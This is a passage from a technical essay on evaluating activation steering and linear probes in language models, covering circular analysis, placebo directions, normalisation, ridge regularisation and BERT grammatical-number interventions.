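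These errors are common. Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think all of these papers' main claims are wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the conclusion. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a related kind of circular reasoning, which presents existing knowledge as new discovery, affected more than three thousand studies over a decade.

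Unlike double dipping, reading with the steering vector raises the score even when there is no noise, and collecting more data doesn't help. The bias from double dipping comes from noise, so it shrinks when the true effect is large relative to the noise.

### Degrees of independence

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend using either independent data or a selection criterion that is inherently independent of the result. But data can be independent in several senses. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), five researchers with different views answered the same questions. Kriegeskorte distinguishes independence of the measurement noise from independence of the people studied. He adds that nobody wants total independence, because then no true effect would appear in both data sets. Thomas Nichols warns that splitting one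 person's scans into two sets leaves that person's peculiarities in both.

The weakest requirement for a reader is that it be trained on different texts from those used to build the steering vector. This protects against quirks of individual texts. But two difference-of-averages directions from halves of one dataset both estimate the same difference, μ₊ − μ₋, so they become more alike as the dataset grows. The directions from Noël's two halves were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), so steering with one and reading with the other would produce nearly the full arithmetic increase. For another published set of prompts, which vary more in wording, the cosine was still 0.931. As with Nichols's brain scans, both halves contain the peculiarities of their source.

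Training the reader on different labels from those used to build the intervention protects against mistakes in the labelling. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) labels its examples by whether the model calls a tool, then uses these labels both to train a probe and to compute a steering vector. If the labels had captured some other difference instead of the decision to call a tool, the probe and the vector would share the error. Labels can also make a reader respond to the wrong property when two properties usually occur together. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained their readers on a subset of their data in which the grammatical number of the subject was statistically independent of that of the noun just before the verb, so that neither would help a reader predict the other.

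*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) built steering vectors for 58 concepts from pairs of passages written by Claude Opus 4.8, and added them to a Qwen model's activations while it processed 48 unrelated web documents. A separate system described the activations in words, and another language model judged whether each description mentioned the concept. The researchers also dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. This criterion was independent of the score they wanted to measure, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend.

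Even different methods can find the same direction, so researchers should report the cosine between w and v. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls for a similar check, between a steering vector and the directions through which the model produces its answer labels. If the cosine is near 1, the reading at the edited layer adds no evidence, because anyone could have calculated it in advance. This does not prove that the reader is contaminated, since a good reader and a good steering vector should both find the same direction if the concept has only one. If the cosine is 0, the reading at that layer is also uninformative, because the reader does not respond to the edit there. I know of no principled cut-off between the two, so a reader also needs other controls.

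### Controls that test the blinding

Placebo directions are vectors that should not add the concept. If the reader's score rises for them too, its rise for the real vector is little evidence that the vector added the concept. The first four placebos in the table come from *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026). The fifth is a vector for an unrelated concept.

| Placebo | Construction | What a rise in the score suggests |
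|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random vector | Random numbers, scaled to the real vector's length | The reader responds to any disturbance |
| Shuffled-label direction | Same texts and method, random labels | The reader responds to the texts or the method, or the placebo still contains part of the real direction |
| Within-class split | Difference between two halves of one class | The reader responds to ordinary variation between texts |
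| Opposite direction | The real vector times −1 | The reader responds to the size of the edit, whatever its sign |
| Unrelated concept | Same method, different concept | The reader responds to the prompt template or to injection as such |

A steered state needs to be compared with a randomly steered one as well as an unsteered one, because a random vector can have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from social events in the stories it wrote. At one strength, the share of social events rose by 17 percentage points in one direction and fell by 24 in the other. But steering in a random direction also lowered the share, so some of the fall may be unrelated to social events.

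Random vectors are an easy test for a linear reader to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosines between 320 random vectors and a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and their standard deviation was only 0.014. If a reader's cosine with the steering vector is 0.1, perhaps because both picked up a little of the same template, it would respond to that vector about seven standard deviations more strongly than to random ones.

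Shuffled-label directions have the opposite weakness. Luo and colleagues built theirs from the differences dᵢ between the two members of each pair of examples, with a random sign εᵢ of +1 or −1 for each pair:

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ.

If the differences mostly lie along one line, flipping some of the signs shortens the sum but leaves it on that line, and rescaling restores its length. The standard deviation of the cosine with the real direction is approximately

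A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the real direction at length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.606 and the measured value 0.577. A quarter of the shuffled directions (25.3%) had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect on the model's answers than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. A placebo like this contains some of the drug, so researchers should report its cosine with the real vector.

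Unrelated concepts fall in between. Across the 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the average cosine between pairs was 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times the value for random vectors of the same dimension. A single unrelated concept could easily overlap with the target by chance, so it is better to use many.

Two vectors of the same length can still disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each vector's strength until all the vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on a set of neutral prompts. This adjustment matters most for a reader downstream of the edit, where a general disturbance can change the score.

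Placebos can't reveal whether a researcher changed the layer or threshold after seeing the results, so researchers have to record those choices beforehand. Luo and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each direction before looking at the outputs that would test it. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, and used a fixed formula to assign each question either to the set for finding directions or to a held-out set. Building and testing a reader takes three sets, one for fitting the weights, one for choosing the layer and threshold, and a final test set that researchers use only once.

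It also helps to include a case where the method should succeed. Aamir and Bin Adil used their procedure to detect whether the user had objected at all, and it reached an AUROC of 1 in all eight models. A broken procedure is therefore unlikely to be the reason it found no usable direction for giving in when applied to models below 7 billion parameters.

### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil also describe five technical choices that can change a study's conclusions. Each could produce a false result in an experiment with a reader.

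Running the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the label in 10% to 12% of cases. An experimenter who ran the steered and unsteered conditions at different precisions could mistake this change for an effect of steering.

The software can cause a similar error. In one experiment, the program that edited activations made Llama-3.1-8B fall into repetitive loops in 13% of cases, against under 1% with the usual program. The comparison was still fair because both arms used the editing program and had the same number of loops. It would have been unfair to compare edited runs from one program with unedited runs from the other.

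Deciding what counts as the behaviour carries two hazards. First, a model that stops defending a correct answer may switch to a wrong one or commit to no answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, emotional objections caused fewer switches than simple ones (an odds ratio of 0.41), but the ratio rose to 1.47 when the researchers counted both outcomes together. Second, the wording of the objections mattered. Models abandoned their answer in 0.9% of cases with the original sentences, and in 25% to 30% with three of the four paraphrases. Many of these were not real retractions. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. The researchers had fixed the wording in advance, so they kept it and graded these replies separately.

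The last hazard is a threshold that doesn't suit the data. The researchers had set the threshold for each attention head at the average of its shuffled-label scores plus two standard deviations. For some heads, the shuffled scores were so spread out that this threshold was almost impossible to reach. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, which was below its own threshold of 0.924 but above 0.821, the threshold that allows for the search over all 784 heads. The researchers reported both the failure under the original rule and the pass under the other one, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of threshold.

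Despite the planning, not every part of the study was blind. To check the language model that graded the answers, one author graded 200 cases without seeing the model's grades, but he knew the hypotheses. His grades matched the model's in 81% of the cases.

### Whether to train on altered states

Training a reader on ordinary text keeps it independent of the experiment, but leaves intervened states out of its training data. Adding some could help, as adding long prompts helped Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes.

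Canby and colleagues discuss the fact that a reader trained on ordinary text has no examples of successful concept removal. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a natural example of a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject whose grammatical number has been deleted.

The main objection to training the reader on intervened states is that nobody knows the right labels. Researchers know whether a long prompt they add to the training data contains an attack, but they do not know whether a steered state contains the concept, which is what they built the reader to find out. If they label each state by what the edit was supposed to do, the reader will learn to predict the intended effect, and its score will indicate that the edit worked even when it did not.

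A compromise is to train the reader on states altered by placebos, such as random vectors, and take the labels from the text. A passage about the ocean keeps the label "ocean" after the researcher adds a random vector. The reader then learns to handle altered states without being trained on the vector under test. This is safer than labelling states by what the researcher intended, but a strong random vector may destroy the concept and make the label wrong, and training on random vectors may not prepare the reader for a concept vector.

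Researchers can also compare a *frozen reader*, trained on unaltered states and then left unchanged, with a *refitted reader*, trained afresh on altered ones. If only the refitted reader detects "ocean" in the steered states, the edit may have encoded the concept in a form the frozen reader can't detect, or the refitted reader may have learned to detect a trace that steering leaves regardless of concept. Injecting "bread" by the same method helps to separate these explanations, because a refitted reader that still detects "ocean" has learned the trace.

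## Theory: how a fixed linear score responds to an altered state

Simple algebra predicts much of how a fixed linear probe's score changes when the model's state is edited. It also separates the part of the score that depends on the model from the part that would be the same even if the model had not been run.

### Reading at the site of the edit

Suppose a researcher adds αv to a state with score s. The new score is

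w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v).

Adding αv to the state changes the probe's score by α(w·v), whatever the text and whatever later layers do with the vector. In the earlier case of steering with the probe's own weights (v = w), this change is α‖w‖².

Adding a vector αv to the model's state raises the score of a linear probe with weights w by α(w·v) at that layer and token. This increase is the same for every text, so repeating the experiment on a thousand texts adds no evidence. Measuring it is mainly useful for checking the software. If the measured increase differs from α(w·v) by more than rounding error, the program probably edited the wrong layer or position.

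Patching is similar. The patched state is h₂, so its score is simply the reader's score for the second text.

A vector at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, even if it is large enough to turn the model's output into gibberish.

### Reading at a later layer

To learn what the model did with an edit, the researcher has to read further on. Let w′ be the weights of a reader fitted to a later layer. At an edited token position, its score changes by

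α(w′·v) + w′·r(α),

where r(α) is the total change in what the attention and MLP steps between the two layers add to the residual stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, divide the final state of a steered transformer in the same way, into a copy of αv that the residual stream carries forward and a remainder that covers everything else.

Only the second term depends on the model's response. The first is again simple arithmetic, now using the later probe's weights. If α(w′·v) = 3 and the later score rises by 3.2, the layers in between contributed only 0.2, and the score mostly reflects the copied vector. If the score rises by 7, those layers amplified the concept, and if it rises by 1, they removed part of it. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a study reports only the total, although subtracting the first term takes one line of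 code.

The copy of the added vector exists only at the positions the researcher edited, because the edit reaches other positions only through attention. If a researcher edits one token and reads the score at a later token and layer, the whole change in the score comes from the model's computation. Many steering experiments, including those of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, add the vector at every position of the prompt, so every reading within the prompt includes the copy.

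In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate stories for emotions such as happiness after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations. When they steered at a single layer, the change appeared on the probe at that layer but disappeared a few layers later. The later layers may have cancelled the edit. Alternatively, the direction for the emotion may differ in later layers, so that w′·v is close to zero and the later probe does not respond to the copy. Calculating α(w′·v) would distinguish the two explanations. If the later layers cancelled the edit, this term would be large, and an almost equal change in the opposite direction would offset it.

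### What normalisation does to the rest of the state

Before each attention or MLP step, a transformer normalises the state. In RMSNorm, a common version, it divides every entry by the root mean square of all entries, then multiplies each by a learned weight. A large injected vector makes the divisor larger, so everything else in the normalised state becomes smaller.

If the injected vector is at right angles to the original state, and η is its length divided by the state's length, normalisation shrinks the original contents by a further factor of

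1 / √(1 + η²).

An injection one tenth as long as the state (η = 0.1) leaves them at 99.5% of their usual size, one as long as the state (η = 1) leaves them at 71%, and one five times as long (η = 5) leaves them at 20%.

A reader fitted to the residual stream does not detect this shrinkage, because it affects the input to the next step and not the residual stream itself. Suppose a researcher injects an "ocean" vector at η = 5 and uses a second reader to check that the edit has not disturbed the tense of the sentence. If that reader's weights are at right angles to the vector, its score does not change, so the edit appears selective even though the next attention step receives the tense information at a fifth of its normal strength.

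The amount of shrinkage depends on η, not on α, so the same α can produce very different amounts of shrinkage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore expresses each injection as a fraction of the typical length of unsteered states at that layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report typical lengths of about 10 for a Llama model, 40 for a Qwen model and 40,000 for a Gemma model. A vector of length 10 is therefore about as long as a typical state in the Llama model but negligible in the Gemma model.

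Normalisation also limits how much the model can respond. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, because every attention and MLP step receives a normalised input, the remainder r(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, while the copy αv keeps growing. At very large α, the final normalised state is just the normalised vector v, and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. In the score of a probe at a later layer, α(w′·v) therefore grows without limit while w′·r(α) does not, so the stronger the injection, the less the score depends on the model's response.

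Weak injections also disrupt the model less relative to the signal they produce. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified model that steering at a small strength α raises the average prediction error in proportion to α², and they measured the same U-shaped curve around zero in real language models. The probe's score changes in proportion to α, so halving a small α halves the signal but cuts the added error to about a quarter.

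In some layers, normalisation weakens the injected vector too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and those for layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those for neighbouring layers. A vector inserted just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 recovered most of the lost performance. A probe on the residual stream before that step would have measured the injected vector at full strength, before normalisation limited its effect.

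### Two classes with the same spread

An idealised case makes it possible to calculate what a reader should report. Assume that the states of texts with and without a concept each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with different averages but the same covariance matrix Σ. The matrix describes how widely the states spread in each direction and which entries vary together. Let Δ be the difference of averages, the usual concept vector. The best linear reader then has the weights

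w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score has a higher AUROC in this case, and that logistic regression estimates the same direction.

The *class gap*, w·Δ, is the difference between the two classes' average scores. By the identity above, injecting αΔ raises the score by α times the class gap.

Suppose the gap is 9 and both classes are equally common. The boundary then lies halfway between the averages, so a typical text without the concept scores −4.5 and a typical text with it scores 4.5. Within each class, the standard deviation of the score is the square root of the gap, which is 3. The AUROC is 0.983, so this reader would pass most tests on ordinary text. The table shows how the score changes when a researcher injects αΔ into a typical state without the concept. The last column compares the new score with the scores of texts that have the concept.

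| α | Score | Probability | Standard deviations from the average text with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | 0.011 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 0.999999 | 3 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 |

At α = 1 the high probability is justified. In this idealised case, adding Δ to every state without the concept gives exactly the distribution of states with the concept, so a steered state is indistinguishable from a natural one.

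At α = 4 the score is nine standard deviations above that of a typical text with the concept, and no ordinary text would produce it. But the probability has only risen from 0.989 to nearly 1, so a researcher who records only the probability can't tell that the state is abnormal. The raw score reveals the abnormality here, but only because the edit had a large component along w. Detecting movement in other directions requires a separate measure of how far a state is from natural ones.

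### Decoding weights and concept directions

The vectors w and Δ usually point in different directions. Δ is the direction in which the states differ between the classes, while w weights the entries of a state to best separate the classes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference using recordings of brain activity.

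In the paper's simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting the second reading cancels the heartbeat. The second sensor's weight is the same size as the first's, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal. If someone tampered with the second sensor to lower its reading by 1, the score would rise by 1, just as if the signal had become stronger.

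In a second example, the average states of two classes differ by 3 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Within each class, the two coordinates have a correlation of about −0.77. With the covariances that Haufe and colleagues chose, the weights Σ⁻¹Δ are roughly (7.1, 14.3), so the second coordinate has twice the weight of the first even though it carries no information about the class. The average scores of the two classes differ by 21.4, and adding 1 to the second coordinate raises the score by 14.3, or two thirds of that gap.

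On natural data, the large weight is correct because a high value in the second coordinate usually comes with a downward chance fluctuation in the first, and the weight compensates for it. An injection raises the second coordinate without lowering the first, so the weight compensates for a fluctuation that did not happen.

To find where a signal lies, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a single score s, the pattern is

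a = Cov(h, s) / Var(s),

the covariance of each entry of the state with the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second coordinate. In the two-class case it is proportional to Δ. So w is the right vector for detecting a concept in natural states, and a is the better guide to how those states change when the concept is present.

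Sadeghi and Becker tested the distinction in three language models. They computed a range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the covariance strongly affects the direction, and when λ is very large, the direction is simply Δ. They used each direction both to detect a concept (truthfulness or sentiment) and to steer towards it, and they adjusted the steering so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

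In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best at a smaller λ than steering. Detection AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for Δ. The strongest steering directions were closer to Δ. For truthfulness, a direction near the best one for detection shifted the model's preference for the true answer 21% to 64% as much as Δ did. For sentiment, the best detection direction steered about as well as Δ, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of this exception to differences between the detection and steering texts.

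At the detection end of the range, the directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ. Injecting Δ raises the score by one class gap, while injecting a vector of the same length along w raises it by one gap divided by the cosine, or 2.2 to 4 gaps. For truthfulness, however, the injection along w changes the model's behavior less, so ranking the two injections by the reader's score would put them in the wrong order.

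Researchers could avoid this problem by using Δ as the reader, but the AUROC figures show how much this can reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

### Quiet directions and regularisation

So far the weights have come from exact values of Σ and Δ. In practice, these values have to be estimated from a limited sample, which creates a further problem along directions in which ordinary states barely vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyses this problem for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. It compares ridge regression with ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty on large weights (λ = 0).

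They first rotate the axes so that no two coordinates of the state are correlated in the training data. The best weight for each coordinate then depends on that coordinate alone:

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the coordinate's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, and n is the number of training examples.

A coordinate unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ·σ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target, and n is the number of training examples. Without regularisation, the probe divides this covariance by σ², which gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ√n). This weight grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Regularisation prevents this by keeping the divisor from falling below λ/n.

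Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate of the state carries the concept, and another is irrelevant and almost constant.

| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ/n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The irrelevant coordinate's covariance is exactly the size expected by chance, yet without regularisation its weight is twice that of the concept. This is hard to notice on ordinary text, where the coordinate typically moves the score by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the concept, and raises the mean squared error on new examples from 0.75 to 0.7501. But an injection can exceed the coordinate's natural range. Adding one unit along the irrelevant coordinate raises the score by 1, twice as much as adding one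 unit of the concept. Regularisation with λ/n = 0.01 reduces that increase to about 0.01 and barely changes the concept's weight.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether real probes have this flaw by using a probe's direction to edit the model and checking whether the output changed as it should. Their measure, the *intervention loss*, is the squared difference between the output after the edit and the correct output for the new value. They compared the two kinds of probe with distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by directly optimising the results of interventions.

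The first test used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state, and the probes had to estimate these probabilities from the activations. In this setting, researchers can calculate the exact correct output for any edit.

The second test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". The probes predicted the year of birth from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. The intervention replaced the state's component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's prompt, which should move the predicted decade to that person's.

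| Model | Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
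| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the unregularised probe had the lowest prediction error, but editing along its direction had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss, but even a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical miss of about two and a half decades, so neither direction gives full control over the predicted decade.

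The unregularised probes put most of their weight on directions that hardly affect the output. In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. Weak directions might still have an effect in combination, so the researchers also ran DAS within the 100 most heavily weighted components in Llama-2-7B and found no direction there that changed the output.

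Testing on held-out examples would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer. In Llama-2-7B, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's hardly changed (0.27 to 0.28). One quiet coordinate adds almost nothing to the error, as in the worked example, but thousands of them add up. In the small transformer, the unregularised probe predicted held-out examples about ten times better than the ridge probe and still failed when used as an edit. Sampling noise can't explain the main result there, because the training data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave open why the quiet directions covary with the target.

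The experiments used the probes' directions to edit states but did not test the probes on states edited in other ways. The Llama-2-7B figures still allow an estimate of how the probes would respond to such edits. Year of birth was scaled to have a variance of 1, so the unregularised probe's predictions have a variance of 1 − 0.067 = 0.933. The states have a variance of 0.021 along this probe's direction, so its weight vector w must have a length of √(0.933/0.021), or about 6.7. A similar calculation that allows for the penalty gives about 0.34 for the ridge probe. Adding a meaningless random vector of length L in d dimensions typically changes a probe's score by L‖w‖/√d. With L = 10 and d = 4,096, this is about 1 standard deviation of birth year for the unregularised probe and 0.05 for the ridge probe.

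As λ increased, the intervention loss fell and then rose again, so more regularisation is not always better. The best ridge probe for Llama-2-7B largely ignored the direction with the greatest variance (25,570), which shows that ridge regression does not simply favour whatever varies most. At very large λ, its weights become proportional to the inputs' covariance with the target.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. Without rescaling, λ/n = 0.01 would halve the weight of a typical direction in the Llama model and have no noticeable effect in the Gemma model.

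Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by its intervention loss. For a blind reader, that loss must not be measured on the edits under test, but a researcher could tune λ on edits of an unrelated concept and then freeze it. So far, the evidence for choosing λ this way comes from only one toy model and one language model, and the theory covers probes for continuous targets, while most probes in practice use logistic regression.

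### False positives, false negatives and saturation

The theory predicts more false positives for some kinds of injection than for others. A difference of averages comes from natural states, so it contains very little of any quiet direction. With 100 texts in each class, sampling error along the irrelevant coordinate in the worked example would be about 0.0014, so even a weight of 1 would add little to the score unless α is huge. Random vectors, vectors found by optimisation, the weight vectors of other probes, and the disturbances that an edit causes in later layers can all contain much more of a quiet direction. A lightly regularised probe should therefore be most misleading for these, and comparatively safe for ordinary concept vectors at moderate strength.

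False negatives can occur even when an edit moves a state by the full difference between the classes. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, adding (3, −1.5) moves the first coordinate from one class average to the other. The score changes by 3 × 7.1 − 1.5 × 14.3, which is zero up to rounding, because this combination resembles the natural variation that the weights are meant to cancel. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the edit will completely change the model's behaviour without changing the score.

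Whether an edit moves a state across the boundary also depends on the state's starting score. In the two-class example, a text two standard deviations below the average of its class has a score of −10.5. Injecting Δ raises it by 9 points, as it does for a typical text, but the new score is −1.5 and the probability is still only 0.18. The number of states that cross the boundary therefore depends on both the strength of the edit and how much the texts' starting scores vary.

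Saturation makes strong injections hard to compare by probability. Between α = 2 and α = 4 in the table, the score rises by 18 points but the probability rises by only about one in a million. Raw scores, expressed in class gaps, keep the difference visible. They also avoid the S-shape that the logistic function gives the reader's probability, whatever the model does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the share of outputs containing a concept also mostly follows an S-shaped curve as α increases, so a close match between that curve and the probability is weak evidence that the reader tracks the behaviour.

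Even the raw score of a linear probe saturates when the probe is applied after normalisation. As the injection strength α grows, the normalised state approaches the normalised form of the injected vector v, so the scores for all texts converge to the same value. At the injection site, before normalisation, the spread of scores across texts does not change. If the spread collapses after normalisation, the injected vector has displaced the content of the texts.

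## Experiments that score interventions with independent readers

Algebra determines how an edit changes a linear score at the site of the edit, but researchers need experiments to find out how far they can trust a reader trained on separate data. Canby and colleagues used such readers to compare six kinds of intervention on BERT, and we can also learn a lot about the readers from their results.

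### Completeness and selectivity in BERT

The edits target the grammatical number of a sentence's subject at the blank where the verb belongs. About 17% of the sentences contain a distractor, a noun just before the verb that is not the subject, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The distractor's number should not affect the verb, so an edit to the subject's number should leave the distractor's number unchanged.

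Canby and colleagues started with more than a million Wikipedia sentences and kept those for which BERT's vocabulary has both the singular and plural forms of the verb. They trained the readers and the probes that guide the edits on separate sets of these sentences, and tested on about 305,000 others. The subject's number and the distractor's number are correlated in ordinary text. In the test set, 29% of distractors are plural after a plural subject, compared with 14% after a singular one. The team removed this correlation from the readers' training data but left it in the data for the editing probes, because researchers can rarely remove it in real experiments. If an editing probe relies partly on the distractor, its edits will also disturb the model's encoding of the distractor's number, which a separate reader can detect.

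The experiments included both linear readers and small nonlinear networks. The nonlinear readers were always more accurate, so the main results use them. In BERT's final layer, they identified the subject's grammatical number in 99.4% of unedited sentences and the distractor's in 88.4%.

To score an edit, the researchers measure the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q,

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

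which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. When a property has only two values, d is just the difference between the two probabilities of "plural". For an edit that should give the subject a new number, the goal is a probability of 1 for the new value, and

completeness = 1 − d(after, goal).

For an edit that should remove number altogether, the goal is an equal probability for each of the k possible values, and

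completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d(after, equal).

Selectivity compares the distractor reader's probabilities before and after the edit,

selectivity = 1 − d(after, before) / m,

where m is the largest distance possible from the starting probabilities. The overall score, called *reliability*, is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS / (C + S).

Suppose an edit is meant to make a subject plural, and the reader then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The distractor reader's probability of "singular" falls by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6. The largest possible fall was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65, or about 0.82. If the edit had been meant to remove number, the same probability of 0.9 would give a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The harmonic mean penalises edits that do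 well on only one measure. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is near 0 because its completeness is near 0.

Three of the six interventions are linear. INLP and a related method, RLACE, try to remove number, while AlterRep tries to reverse it. The other three, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, also try to reverse it, but they borrow techniques for fooling image classifiers. They change each entry of the state by at most a small amount ε, in whatever way makes a nonlinear probe most confident of the new value. The results for the final layer are:

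| Intervention | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverse | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Reverse | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

Every method has a strength setting, and stronger edits are generally more complete but less selective. The researchers used the readers' scores to choose the setting with the highest reliability, so each row shows a method at its best. Choosing settings this way can't have inflated the scores much by chance, because there were so many test sentences.

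The three gradient methods are the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep is the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE are last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly towards the end, where the output layer has to read it. The methods rank in the same order at each layer when the readers are linear, so the pattern can't be mainly because edits guided by nonlinear probes score higher with nonlinear readers.

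Selectivity also depends on how the reader responds to unfamiliar states. FGSM changes every entry of the state by the full ε, which was 0.112 at the best setting. Across BERT's 768 entries, the total change has length 3.1 and is spread over many directions in which ordinary states may barely vary. A distractor reader with large weights on those directions would change its prediction even if the information about the distractor were intact. The selectivity of about 0.4 may therefore overstate how much the gradient methods damage that information.

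### Perfect completeness and shared directions

AlterRep's completeness of 1.000 is somewhat suspect because the readers and its probes were trained on the same kind of text. Each training set had about 610,000 sentences, roughly twice as many as the test set. With that much data, two linear probes for the same property will probably have similar directions, as Noël's two halves did. An edit that pushes the state across one probe's boundaries would then also push it across the other's, regardless of how it affects the model's later computation.

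The score is also higher than real sentences would get. The reader is wrong about 0.6% of unedited sentences, and in those cases it gives the true value a probability below 0.5. Its average probability for the true value is therefore at most 0.994 + 0.006 × 0.5 = 0.997. After AlterRep, the average for the intended value is 1.000. The reader therefore classifies edited states as plural more consistently than states from plural sentences, as one would expect if the edit overshoots. The difference could also arise without overshooting, because BERT itself may encode the wrong value for some sentences. In those cases the reader would be right about the state and wrong only about the sentence, and an edit could correct the state.

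Changing the type of reader is one way to test for shared directions. When Canby and colleagues switched to linear readers, AlterRep became less selective, while INLP and RLACE became more complete and less selective. They had expected this because a nonlinear reader can still use information that a linear edit does not change. The scores therefore depend partly on how similar the reader is to the probe used to make the edit, but the ranking of the methods does not.

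BERT's own output is another check, because the researchers did not train the output layer. On unedited sentences, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. At most intervention strengths, applying AlterRep in the final layer reduced this accuracy almost to zero, so BERT nearly always chose the verb form with the opposite grammatical number. But only the final layer's state goes straight to the output layer, so this check does not apply to edits in earlier layers.

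A more direct test is an edit that uses no probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, published in May 2026, build one from the model's output layer, which has a weight vector for every word in the vocabulary. To change a singular subject to a plural one, their method, HDMI, moves the state in the direction that raises the score of "lock" relative to "locks". In the final layer this direction is always

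v = w_lock − w_locks,

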